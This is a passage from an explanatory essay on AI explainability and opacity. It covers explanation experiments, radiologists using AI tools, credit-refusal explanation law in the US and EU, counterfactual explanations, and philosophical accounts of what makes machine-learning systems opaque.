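The second study, with 161 people, pooled the judgments of earlier participants instead of asking each user for their own. When the researchers chose reviews at random for each person, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that people accepted, fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews, selective explanations again failed to improve decisions, yet people still reported understanding the AI better. If the researchers had measured only how well people felt they understood the AI, the explanations would have appeared successful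 in both cases.

The improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers designed the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the reviews, though it is normally right about 80% of the time. Their figures imply that people accepted about 94% of correct predictions with the ordinary highlights and 95% with the selective ones. If people behaved the same way when the classifier was right at its normal rate, their accuracy would rise from about 86% to 90%, a gain of roughly 4 percentage points instead of 7.

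Neither study had a group that saw the classifier's predictions without any highlights. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people accept bad advice, so selective explanations may only have reduced the harm that ordinary highlights cause. If so, showing no explanation might have worked just as well.

Selective explanations probably helped because people knew which words should matter in a film review. In one positive review, the classifier treated words such as "this" and "to" as signs of a negative opinion. Greying out such words increased the share of highlights that supported the right answer. In the randomly chosen reviews that the classifier got wrong, that share rose from 35.9% to 43.5%.

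But those odd words had helped cause the wrong prediction. In Burrell's spam filter, the same method would probably grey out "our", the word with the largest weight, and keep "money". This might help someone decide whether a particular email is spam, but it might also give the filter's owner the false reassurance that Burrell warned about. Lai and colleagues recognise that selecting parts of an explanation can make it less faithful to the model. One of their suggestions is to keep the original explanation and highlight the parts that people would find relevant, which would let the owner see that "our" had counted.

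## What people are told when a deployed system decides

The researchers in the film-review experiments knew the right answer to every case, but radiologists using AI tools in a hospital do not, and they often never get full feedback on what happened to the patient. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what radiologists did when a tool disagreed with them and gave no reason.

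### Three departments and their tools

The study took place at a large American teaching hospital that the paper calls Urbanside. Over ten months starting in January 2019, the researchers observed radiologists for over 500 hours, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

Each of the three departments had its own neural-network tool. The chest department's tool circled possible lung nodules, which can be cancerous, on CT scans. The breast department's tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The children's department's tool estimated "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton, from a hand X-ray. Published research had found the tools' results broadly comparable to those of radiologists.

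The radiologists formed their own judgment first and then looked at the tool's result. In all three departments, the two differed more often than not. One breast radiologist couldn't see why the tool had marked some specks of calcium but not others that looked identical to her.

The chest radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on each circle, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan and looking at the patient's older scans. The tool had circled three areas that one of them, Dr T, had not considered nodules. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When a technical fault made the tool unavailable, his colleague Dr V put a case aside to wait for it, and reluctantly finished her report when it did not come back.

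The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it. They each typically saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. The tool also flagged many things they had already judged harmless.

In the children's department, the radiologists wanted to understand the tool but had little information to help them. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, while the radiologists compared the X-ray with a textbook that had one picture for each year. When they disagreed with the tool, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again and rarely changed their minds.

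Lebovitz and colleagues call what the chest radiologists did "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the lung, and the tool gave no reasons for its output. Dr F, for example, decided that two areas the tool had circled were normal parts of bones, which can look like nodules. This gave him a good reason to reject the circles without knowing why the tool had drawn them. The resemblance was a plausible explanation, but he had no way to confirm it.

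*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with them critically. The chest radiologists did so without that understanding, but the children's department supports the argument better. Dr D said that she and her colleagues might disagree with the tool if it was using the wrist bones, but nobody could tell her whether it was. The tool's developers had a method for producing saliency maps, but Urbanside had not installed it. A map might have answered her question if it depended on what the network had learned.

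Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three explanations for the difference between departments: how much the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how little time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. A CT scan offers far more to examine than an X-ray of one hand. But three departments are too few to separate these influences, and the study did not establish whether using the tools improved diagnoses.

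The head of AI research at Urbanside thought that tools didn't need to explain anything as long as they performed well. Lebovitz and colleagues consider this view disconnected from practice. They observed that radiologists wanted explanations, which doesn't prove that they needed them. But if a tool and a radiologist are about equally accurate overall, their track records don't show which of them is right when they disagree about a patient. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar want to clearly separate the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. This could reduce the number of disagreements that someone has to resolve.

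### Reasons in an American refusal letter

A radiologist who doubts a tool can look at the scan and overrule it, but a refused loan applicant cannot overrule the lender's decision. What she learns about it depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must be ready to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal factor even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of her car as an example.

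The law therefore requires the reasons to be faithful, but not to explain much. MYCIN's users could read the rule, whereas a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so someone who has lived at her address for three years might not know whether the lender would have preferred one year or ten.

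For lenders that use a scoring system, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing score. Suppose the people who narrowly passed our lender's test have an average income of 60 thousand, 1.5 missed payments and three years at their address, which gives a score of 0.1.

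| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.3 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortfall from those who narrowly passed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, so the baseline again determines whether missed payments or income comes first. The regulation allows either baseline. With only three factors, a careful lender would probably mention both missed payments and income. But the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender with 100 factors could write quite different letters depending on the method.

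Both methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score, which isn't true of a neural network. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity when a model has no separate points to compare. A lender would probably have to use an attribution method, and different attribution methods often give different results.

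America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* summarises a CFPB circular which held that a lender using a "black-box" algorithm must give clear and accurate reasons even if it doesn't understand the algorithm. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) repeated that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists its 2022 circular on complex algorithms and its 2023 circular on sample forms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation and its commentary remain in place, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons.

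A larger change came in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three amendments that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns the reasons given for a refusal. One eliminates the "effects test", which allowed people to challenge a lending rule because it disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose giving points for years at an address led our lender to refuse more applicants from one ethnic group. The letter would cite "length of residence" both before and after the amendment, but an applicant could no longer use the regulation to challenge the lender's rule because of its effects.

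Courts may still reverse the amendment. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and others sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. It also reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed in October, and says the amended regulation remains in effect.

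### A phone contract in Vienna

European law requires more than a list of factors. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

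The company gave CK a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It then went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose anything further. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company sent her nothing more, but when CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the company had done enough.

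CK challenged that decision too, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The court also had signs that the company's explanation was untrue. The information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The expert wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the EU court how much of this the law required.

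On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must enable her to understand which of her data the company used, so that she can express her point of view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

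The bank that showed Lucie every step of SmartCredit's calculation would fall short of this standard. Our lender's formula is a less obvious case, because the Court objected to *complex* formulas and this one fits on one line.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The Court added that if the real assessment differed from the one reported to CK, the company would have to explain the difference. A plausible account produced after the decision would presumably not be enough if it misreported how the company reached the result, although the Court did not discuss particular explanation methods.

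It is less clear that the judgment gives people a right to a justification. The Court writes that they need to understand the reasons that led to a decision, but it requires the company to explain how it got from the data to the result. When CK contested the decision, she could argue about whether that procedure was a good one.

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So CK did not automatically get the list of other people's scores, and Austria can't keep a law that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court has much the same role as the independent auditor in Burrell's discussion of secrecy. But a judge who receives a network's weights in confidence may be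 no better able to interpret them than Lucie was, and the Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

The rules at issue in CK concern decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, also applies when a person makes the decision based on a system's output. It covers certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

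A system's role in a decision can be hard to report. Loan officers may differ as much in how seriously they take a credit score as the chest and breast radiologists did with their systems, and a reader could not tell from the score how much it mattered to them. The American commentary treats mixed decisions more mechanically. The reasons must come from the score if an applicant fails at the scoring stage, and from the loan officer's review if she passes that stage and the officer then refuses her.

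### The nearest change that would have helped

The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation in which the company told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, which describe the nearest change to the input that would have altered the outcome.

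A computer can search for that change by looking for an altered input *x′* that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input *x*′, and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second keeps the change to the input small. The program increases *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. The search needs the model's outputs but no interpretation of its weights, so a lender could use it on a network that nobody understands.

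Our lender's formula is simple enough to work this out by hand. The applicant is 1.3 points short, and each extra thousand of income adds 0.05 points, so she needs another 1.3 ÷ 0.05 = 26 thousand. Removing one missed payment would bring her score only to −0.5, so both would have to be removed.

To decide which change is nearest, the lender has to compare changes in income, measured in thousands, with changes in the number of missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed dividing each change by a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding the results. Suppose missed payments typically vary by one and time at an address by four years, while income typically varies by 20 thousand in one region and 8 thousand in another.

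| Change | New score | Distance, first region | Distance, second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 66 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.25 |
| Missed payments from two to none | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Years at address from 3 to 16 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| One missed payment fewer and income of 50 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The nearest change is a higher income in the first region and fewer missed payments in the second. The applicant and the formula are the same in both regions, and only the other people in the data differ. She would have no reason to care about those people when deciding what to do.

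A counterfactual explanation can still be very useful to a rejected loan applicant. It gives her a definite target, which a stated reason such as "length of residence" does not. It can also expose an error. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute.

But the nearest change may not be possible. She can't undo payments she has missed, and waiting 13 years for a loan is impractical. The changes can also affect one another. If she has to move house for a better-paid job, her years at the address fall to zero, and she would need an income of 72 instead of 66. The formula can't predict this because it doesn't include how people come to earn more. A lender could give her several options and leave out the impossible ones, but someone would have to decide what is possible for her.

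When a network has as many inputs as SmartCredit, the smallest change that would reverse a decision might not mean anything to a person. A search could find that Lucie would get the mortgage if thousands of her 100,000 numbers were slightly different, much as a few pieces of tape can stop a network from recognising a stop sign. The lender could restrict the search to changes she would understand, but it would then be choosing the terms of the explanation.

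A single counterfactual also leaves out the factors it doesn't change. If the lender tells our applicant only that she needed an income of 66, she won't find out that it also gives points for years at an address. In Europe the lender would also have to tell her which of her data it had used. She could then at least object to the use of her years at an address, but she still wouldn't know whether using them was fair.

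## What "opacity" has been taken to mean

Many people who get a refusal like this would call the lender's system opaque. Burrell used that word for secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. According to the blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, she never defined what the three have in common, and the mismatch is a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of science.

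### Steps that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced this idea of opacity to explain what was new about computer simulations. In 2004 he called many simulations opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). A scientist may understand a simulation's equations well, but the computer applies them so many times, usually starting each round from the results of the last, that nobody can follow the calculation from beginning to end.

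*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gave a more exact definition. A process is epistemically (that is, in terms of knowledge) opaque to a person X at a time t if "X does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

If our lender keeps its formula secret, the formula is opaque to the applicant but not essentially opaque, because the lender could show it to her. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to human beings, but he accepted that a mathematical discovery could remove the opacity if it gave scientists a solution they could write down and use instead of the long calculation. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given a person's limited time, money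 and computing power. On that reading, better tools can reduce what is essentially opaque.

This definition of opacity can apply to more than machines. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people used to explain some natural and psychological processes by "sympathy", a mechanism whose start and end they could see but whose workings they could not. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings were in a similar position regarding their own choice.

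Knowing every step of a process might still not be enough to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer following every molecule in a glass of water. The printout would contain everything that happened, but a reader could not find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

Humphreys later described a comparable problem in neural networks, which he called representational opacity. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that the term covers both how a network constructs its model, which researchers know only in outline, and the representations themselves. These representations are implicit, so researchers have to infer what they refer to, often without a known method. They are also distributed, with each unit helping to represent many things, as in superposition. Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado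 asked whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable because they match no familiar concept.

If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, the representations are less distributed than Humphreys supposed, but researchers would still have to work out what each neuron refers to. The Dallas experiment shows that they can sometimes do this without following every step of the calculation, since they identified the features for Texas while most of the steps remained unexplained.

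### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) argues that Humphreys put too much emphasis on speed and on following steps. Even a very simple calculation happens too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can read the record afterwards. Following the steps for one input may also reveal little about the rest of the program, for example if that input immediately produces an error message.

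Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it through "kludges", patches that programmers add to make the model work even though no theory calls for them. After enough patches, the model may no longer follow the algorithm it is described as using.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Physicians could read MYCIN's rules in English without knowing how its code carried them out. Mistakes in the code can go unnoticed for a long time. Physicists working on a sky survey discovered coding errors by running the same model in two standard software packages and comparing the results.

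Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of a program, including the machine and data used. Cosmic rays can corrupt data from a telescope on a balloon, and nobody could discover this from the algorithm or code alone. Creel also includes hidden problems in the data, such as arrest records that reflect biased policing. The word "george" in the old spam collection is a harmless example.

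A person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. Creel notes that a programmer could trace how each neuron in a fairly small neural network responds to a picture, and predict the network's answer, but still lack functional transparency because they wouldn't know why the network classifies pictures correctly.

This assumes there is one high-level procedure to discover. Méloux and colleagues found a tiny network that matched two incompatible procedures equally well, even when they intervened on its units. If that also happens in larger networks, a researcher could know everything about a network and still have no single algorithm to report.

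### Different people, different questions

Creel's analysis concerns skilled people who have access to the system. Zednik starts from the various people who deal with a system, using the example of one that assesses loan risk for a bank. A teller must know that dates of birth are entered as YYYYMMDD, and an officer in the back office must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and an engineer who wants to correct that needs to know which internal variables are responsible.

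According to Zednik, a system is opaque only relative to a person, and what would make it transparent depends on that person's question. He classifies these questions with a scheme adapted from David Marr, who studied vision. "What" questions are about which output goes with which input, and "why" questions are about what regularity in the world the system's behaviour corresponds to. Engineers also ask "how" questions, which are about what happens between input and output.

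Zednik illustrates the difference with a story he admits is probably untrue. A network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from those of enemy tanks, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone who knew only *what* the network did would think it recognised tanks. To learn *why* it gave the right answers, they would have to notice the weather. Zednik therefore thinks that many people need to look at the world rather than inside the system.

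Zednik expects loan applicants to be among them. His view seems too narrow in two ways. The Court of Justice decided that CK was entitled to know the procedure actually applied to her data, and asking about that procedure is at least partly asking a "how" question. And when our applicant asks why three years at her address gave her so few points, Zednik's kind of answer would be that people who had moved recently repaid less often. She may accept that and still want to know why it should count against her.

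### Who could find out

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts cases of opacity by who doesn't know how the system reached its output and whether anyone could find out. Under *shallow* opacity, the person affected doesn't know, but the institution could find out and tell her, as when a bank says only "the system has decided." Müller regards this as a matter of power, and it can occur with any kind of program.

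Under *standard* opacity, the experts don't know either. Müller attributes this to machine learning, because training finds patterns that the programmers did not put there and may be unable to explain.

*Deep* opacity is opacity that no expert could remove. Müller's examples concern data more than models. Suppose the lender publishes its old loan records with the names removed. It can test whether current methods would identify anyone, but it can't rule out that a later method, or combining the records with another dataset, would. An unusual nationality might be enough to identify someone. This would be a problem even if the lender had never trained a model, so "deep" is a slightly misleading name. A network's weights can be very hard to interpret without being deeply opaque.

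Müller traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions. He approves of Durán and Formanek's revision of Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to someone who can't access and survey all the steps of its *justification*. But this fits poorly with his account of shallow opacity, where he says the institution could find a justification if it wanted. Our lender could find its formula, but it would still have to argue that the weights were fair.

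### Not knowing how a network learned

The definitions so far mostly concern how a finished system reaches an output. Florian Boge's 2022 paper, as Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, distinguished two things that people may not know about a deep neural network: how it learns (*h-opacity*) and what it has learned (*w-opacity*). With Burrell's digit network, a researcher might want to know why training produced its 25 hidden units when another run produced different ones, or what those units detect.

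Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change and what effects appear during training. They compare training with complex systems in nature and find three shared properties that make training hard to understand.

One is sensitivity to starting conditions. Biologists use a simple formula to study how populations change from one generation to the next:

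next value = 4 × current value × (1 − current value)

Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.530, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Anyone can check each step, but nobody could guess the result from the formula.

Training also depends on the starting weights. If they push many neurons into a range where their output barely responds to their input, the corrections to the weights become tiny and learning may stall. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned with one method of choosing starting weights and failed to learn with another. This is a looser kind of sensitivity than in the population formula, because the researchers changed how they chose all the weights instead of slightly adjusting a few. Stein and Raidl accept that their conclusion depends on what counts as a small change.

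Another property is feedback. In the usual method of training, each step changes a weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope measures how quickly the error would rise if that weight alone increased, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. But the slope also depends on the current values of the other weights. When one weight changes, it can alter the next correction to all the others, and their changes then affect it. So there is usually no simple chain of causes leading from the data to one final weight.

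The last property is sensitivity to context, which for a network means its training data and their order. Koh and Liang changed one training image too slightly for people to see, and this reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Learning opacity can remain even when engineers record every weight at every step. According to Stein and Raidl, engineers still cannot anticipate the general effect of a choice without running the training. They often have to choose settings by trial and error. This gap in knowledge matters more to someone designing a network than to someone refused a loan. Knowing how to predict the course of training would not help our applicant understand what her years at an address had to do with the decision.

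### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare if the person and the question stay the same. Suppose a skilled programmer from outside the organisation wants to know how a system reached one output. She might have all of MYCIN's rules, every weight in Burrell's spam filter, or the public code and weights of a large language model. In a fourth case, the system is the lender's formula, which is very simple but secret. Boge, and Stein and Raidl, devised their terms for neural networks, but the table also applies them to the filter and the formula, since training produced those too.

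| What the definition asks | MYCIN, rules printed | Spam filter, weights printed | Language model, weights public | Lender's formula, secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know every step? | Yes, with patience | Yes | No, and no person could | No, but the lender could tell her |
| Does she know what justifies the steps? | For some rules | No | No | No |
| Which of algorithm, code and run does she know? | Algorithm | Algorithm | The run, if she does it herself | Excluded, because the obstacle is secrecy |
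| Does she know what regularity in the world it relies on? | Mostly | Partly | Only in a few studied cases | No |
| Is the opacity shallow or standard? | Neither | Neither, if tracing the sum is enough | Standard | Shallow |
| Is there learning opacity? | No, nobody trained it | Very little | Yes | Very little |

The language model is opaque in nearly every sense, but what the programmer lacks differs from one sense to the next. She can record every number in a run on her own computer and still not know the algorithm. She does know the filter's algorithm, but to know what happened on a particular occasion she would need the email as it was after the program had shortened its words.

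Whether MYCIN and the filter count as transparent or opaque depends on whether a person has to know the justification. Wood and Rebera call rule-based AI generally transparent, which is correct if knowing the rules is enough, but MYCIN's rules did not include an explanation of why steroids are evidence of *E. coli*.

The definitions also differ on the lender's secret formula. Humphreys and Müller clearly count it as opaque, but Creel deliberately leaves secrecy out. If the lender published the formula, the programmer would immediately be in the same position as with the spam filter. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar real case, the COMPAS risk score, which its owner keeps from the public although its documentation suggests that it is simple enough to understand.

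### Relevant to what?

Several of these disagreements come from the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys says that what is relevant depends on the kind of process, and that people can differ about it. One mathematician may need a certain step to accept a proof, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Stein and Raidl observe that writers often leave the phrase vague. It can cover only the steps of a calculation, or also the choices people made when building the model.

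Zednik tries to define a relevant element more precisely, as one that the person knows and can cite to explain the output or some other part of the process. Taken literally, this would make opacity impossible, because the person would know every relevant element by definition. He presumably means an element she could cite if she knew it. But then we can't say which elements are relevant until we know what explains the output, which is usually what researchers studying a large network are trying to discover. For example, nobody could have listed the Texas features as relevant before finding them.

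Humphreys also requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. A model would therefore count as opaque both to someone who understood everything about it except one minor step and to someone who knew nothing about it.

### Opaque to whom, and how much?

Humphreys defines opacity as a relation between a process and a person at a time, and Zednik's work suggests adding the person's question to that relation. In ordinary use, people leave most of this out and just call a system opaque. Wood and Rebera, for example, call virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque, although they also stress that opacity can depend on the user. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers apply the word sometimes to AI systems and sometimes to the situation of the people trying to understand them, and that it isn't always clear whether these writers are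 worried about the same problems.

The short form causes confusion mainly when people lack different pieces of knowledge. The teller who doesn't know the date format and the engineer who can't find the source of a bias both face opacity in Zednik's sense, but the teller needs only a label next to the box on the screen.

There is a case for treating opacity as partly a property of the system. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some cases do not arise from any limitation of the person. Stein and Raidl similarly conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning and not from limited minds. They are right that a better-trained engineer would face the same difficulty. But their standard is whether a researcher can anticipate results without exact calculation, which depends on the researcher as well as the network. It seems better to say that the system's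 structure explains why no human can anticipate results this way.

Opacity also comes in degrees, but there is no agreed way to measure them. Humphreys mentions that one could define partial opacity but leaves this to the reader. Wood and Rebera adopt a description of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine", which suggests counting those elements. If someone knows all but one of the spam filter's 1,899 weights, the count is the same whichever weight is missing. But she can predict nearly every result if the missing weight is for "Nigeria", whereas she will get some emails wrong if it is for "our".

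People don't agree on what to count when measuring the opacity of large networks. Cammarata's figure for neurons with one main function is far from Hilton's figure for how much researchers understand, but the two describe different things, and neither is the definitive measure of opacity.

### One word for many gaps

Someone who calls a system opaque is saying that somebody lacks knowledge, but not which knowledge would help. If the refused applicant complains that the formula is opaque, the lender might send her the weights, the records behind them, an income that would have been enough for approval, or an argument for counting years at an address. Each could be a sensible reply, but she might have wanted only one of them.

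Defenders of the word "opacity" can answer that its breadth is useful. A person refused a loan without explanation often can't tell what is stopping her from understanding the decision. She may find first that the lender withholds information, then that she can't understand what it does disclose, and finally that an expert can't interpret it either. The word covers all three obstacles while she works out which one she faces. Creel's three forms have a similar purpose, which is to help people identify the kind of opacity they need to reduce.

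Researchers also keep describing new kinds of opacity. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses "update opacity", which arises when developers update a model already in use. It also reports the view that there are several black box problems rather than one. Someone who holds that view can still use "opacity" as a general term, much as physicians use "infection" for conditions that need different drugs.

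This is a good defence as long as people say which kind of opacity they mean. It works best for obstacles to finding out how a system reached its output. The programmer who can inspect the whole spam filter has overcome those obstacles, but she still can't say why "our" should make an email suspicious. To call the filter opaque to her, we would have to count an argument for treating "our" as suspicious among the filter's relevant elements, even though the filter contains no such argument.

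## Whether opacity is the right complaint

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes nonintuitive models from inscrutable ones. People can follow a nonintuitive model's rules but can't find a sensible explanation of why the rules should hold. The spam filter is an example, because the programmer can read all of it but can't say why "our" should count against an email. An inscrutable model has rules so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Selbst and Barocas think that calls for explanation usually treat these as one problem, although solving one can leave the other unsolved.

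### Visible rules that make no sense

The legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real credit-scoring system that gave applicants points for the time they had spent at their address:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |

Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had lived at the same address for seven and a half years. Our refused applicant, with three years at her address, would get 12 points fewer than somebody who moved in last month. Selbst and Barocas offer this as an example of complexity, because the points fall and later rise. Anyone can read the table, but it is harder to explain why the points follow this pattern. Perhaps people who have just moved have recently passed a landlord's checks, but the opposite pattern would be just as easy to explain, since moving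 is expensive.

A readable model does let people catch some mistakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the hospital records was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came in earlier and got faster, more focused treatment. Anyone who knows a little medicine can see that asthma itself doesn't protect people. A network that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about this example, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. The mistake looks obvious and is easy to explain by saying that wolves live in snowy places, but they would have found the same story about huskies just as convincing.

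Intuition helps less when a pattern is merely strange. In one study, employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved said this showed they were informed consumers who made active choices. But such people might just as easily be the first to look for a better job. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

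The legal scholar Pauline Kim gives the best reply in defence of readable models. She argues that people need to see which behaviour or attribute drives a decision before they can argue about whether it should count. Selbst and Barocas accept that people have to deal with inscrutability first, but point out that seeing the rule doesn't settle the argument.

Kim would therefore restrict models to features with an intuitive connection to the outcome. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model uses musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. If the employer can't explain why musical taste predicts good work, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really detecting group membership. Selbst and Barocas object that it might be detecting some other characteristic nobody has thought of. They are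 right that the lack of an explanation proves little, but the presumption seems reasonable as a rule about the burden of proof, because the employer has the data to investigate and the job applicant doesn't.

Selbst and Barocas also propose that companies document how they built their models. A lender would record whether it was trying to avoid defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and which alternatives it considered. The notes that explained why "george" counted in an email's favour show how useful this can be. Documentation could likewise explain the odd table of points, for example by showing that the records of recent movers came mostly from one prosperous town. That would give an applicant better grounds for a challenge than the table alone, though it would not make the table fair.

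### Weak links to the world

A lender mainly needs to predict who will repay, but scientists often want a model to help them understand a phenomenon. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that a model's complexity limits this understanding much less than people assume. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

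A completely transparent model can have this problem. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he designed for coins on a checkerboard, has two kinds of actor. Each actor stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, although every actor would have accepted being in a minority. Schelling showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but studying the model could not establish whether they did so in real cities. That question remained open until researchers collected some limited evidence years later.

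Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma network | Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already judge moles by their appearance |
| Deep Patient | Future illnesses, from medical records | Mixed, because some patterns may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
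| Dating-photo network | Whether someone identifies as gay, from their face | Very weak for the researchers' theory about hormones before birth |

Given five pictures of each person, the dating-photo network could tell a gay person from a straight one with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. But it partly relied on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, neither of which has anything to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that since the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't be why one helps people understand its subject and another doesn't.

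This comparison shows that a network can be informative without being transparent. Opacity may still be harmful, though, because people may need to know what a network responds to before they can check its link to the world. Medical knowledge about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network uses the appearance of the mole. Suppose doctors had put a ruler beside the moles that worried them before taking the photographs. The network could then be very accurate by detecting rulers, and knowledge of dermatology would not reveal this.

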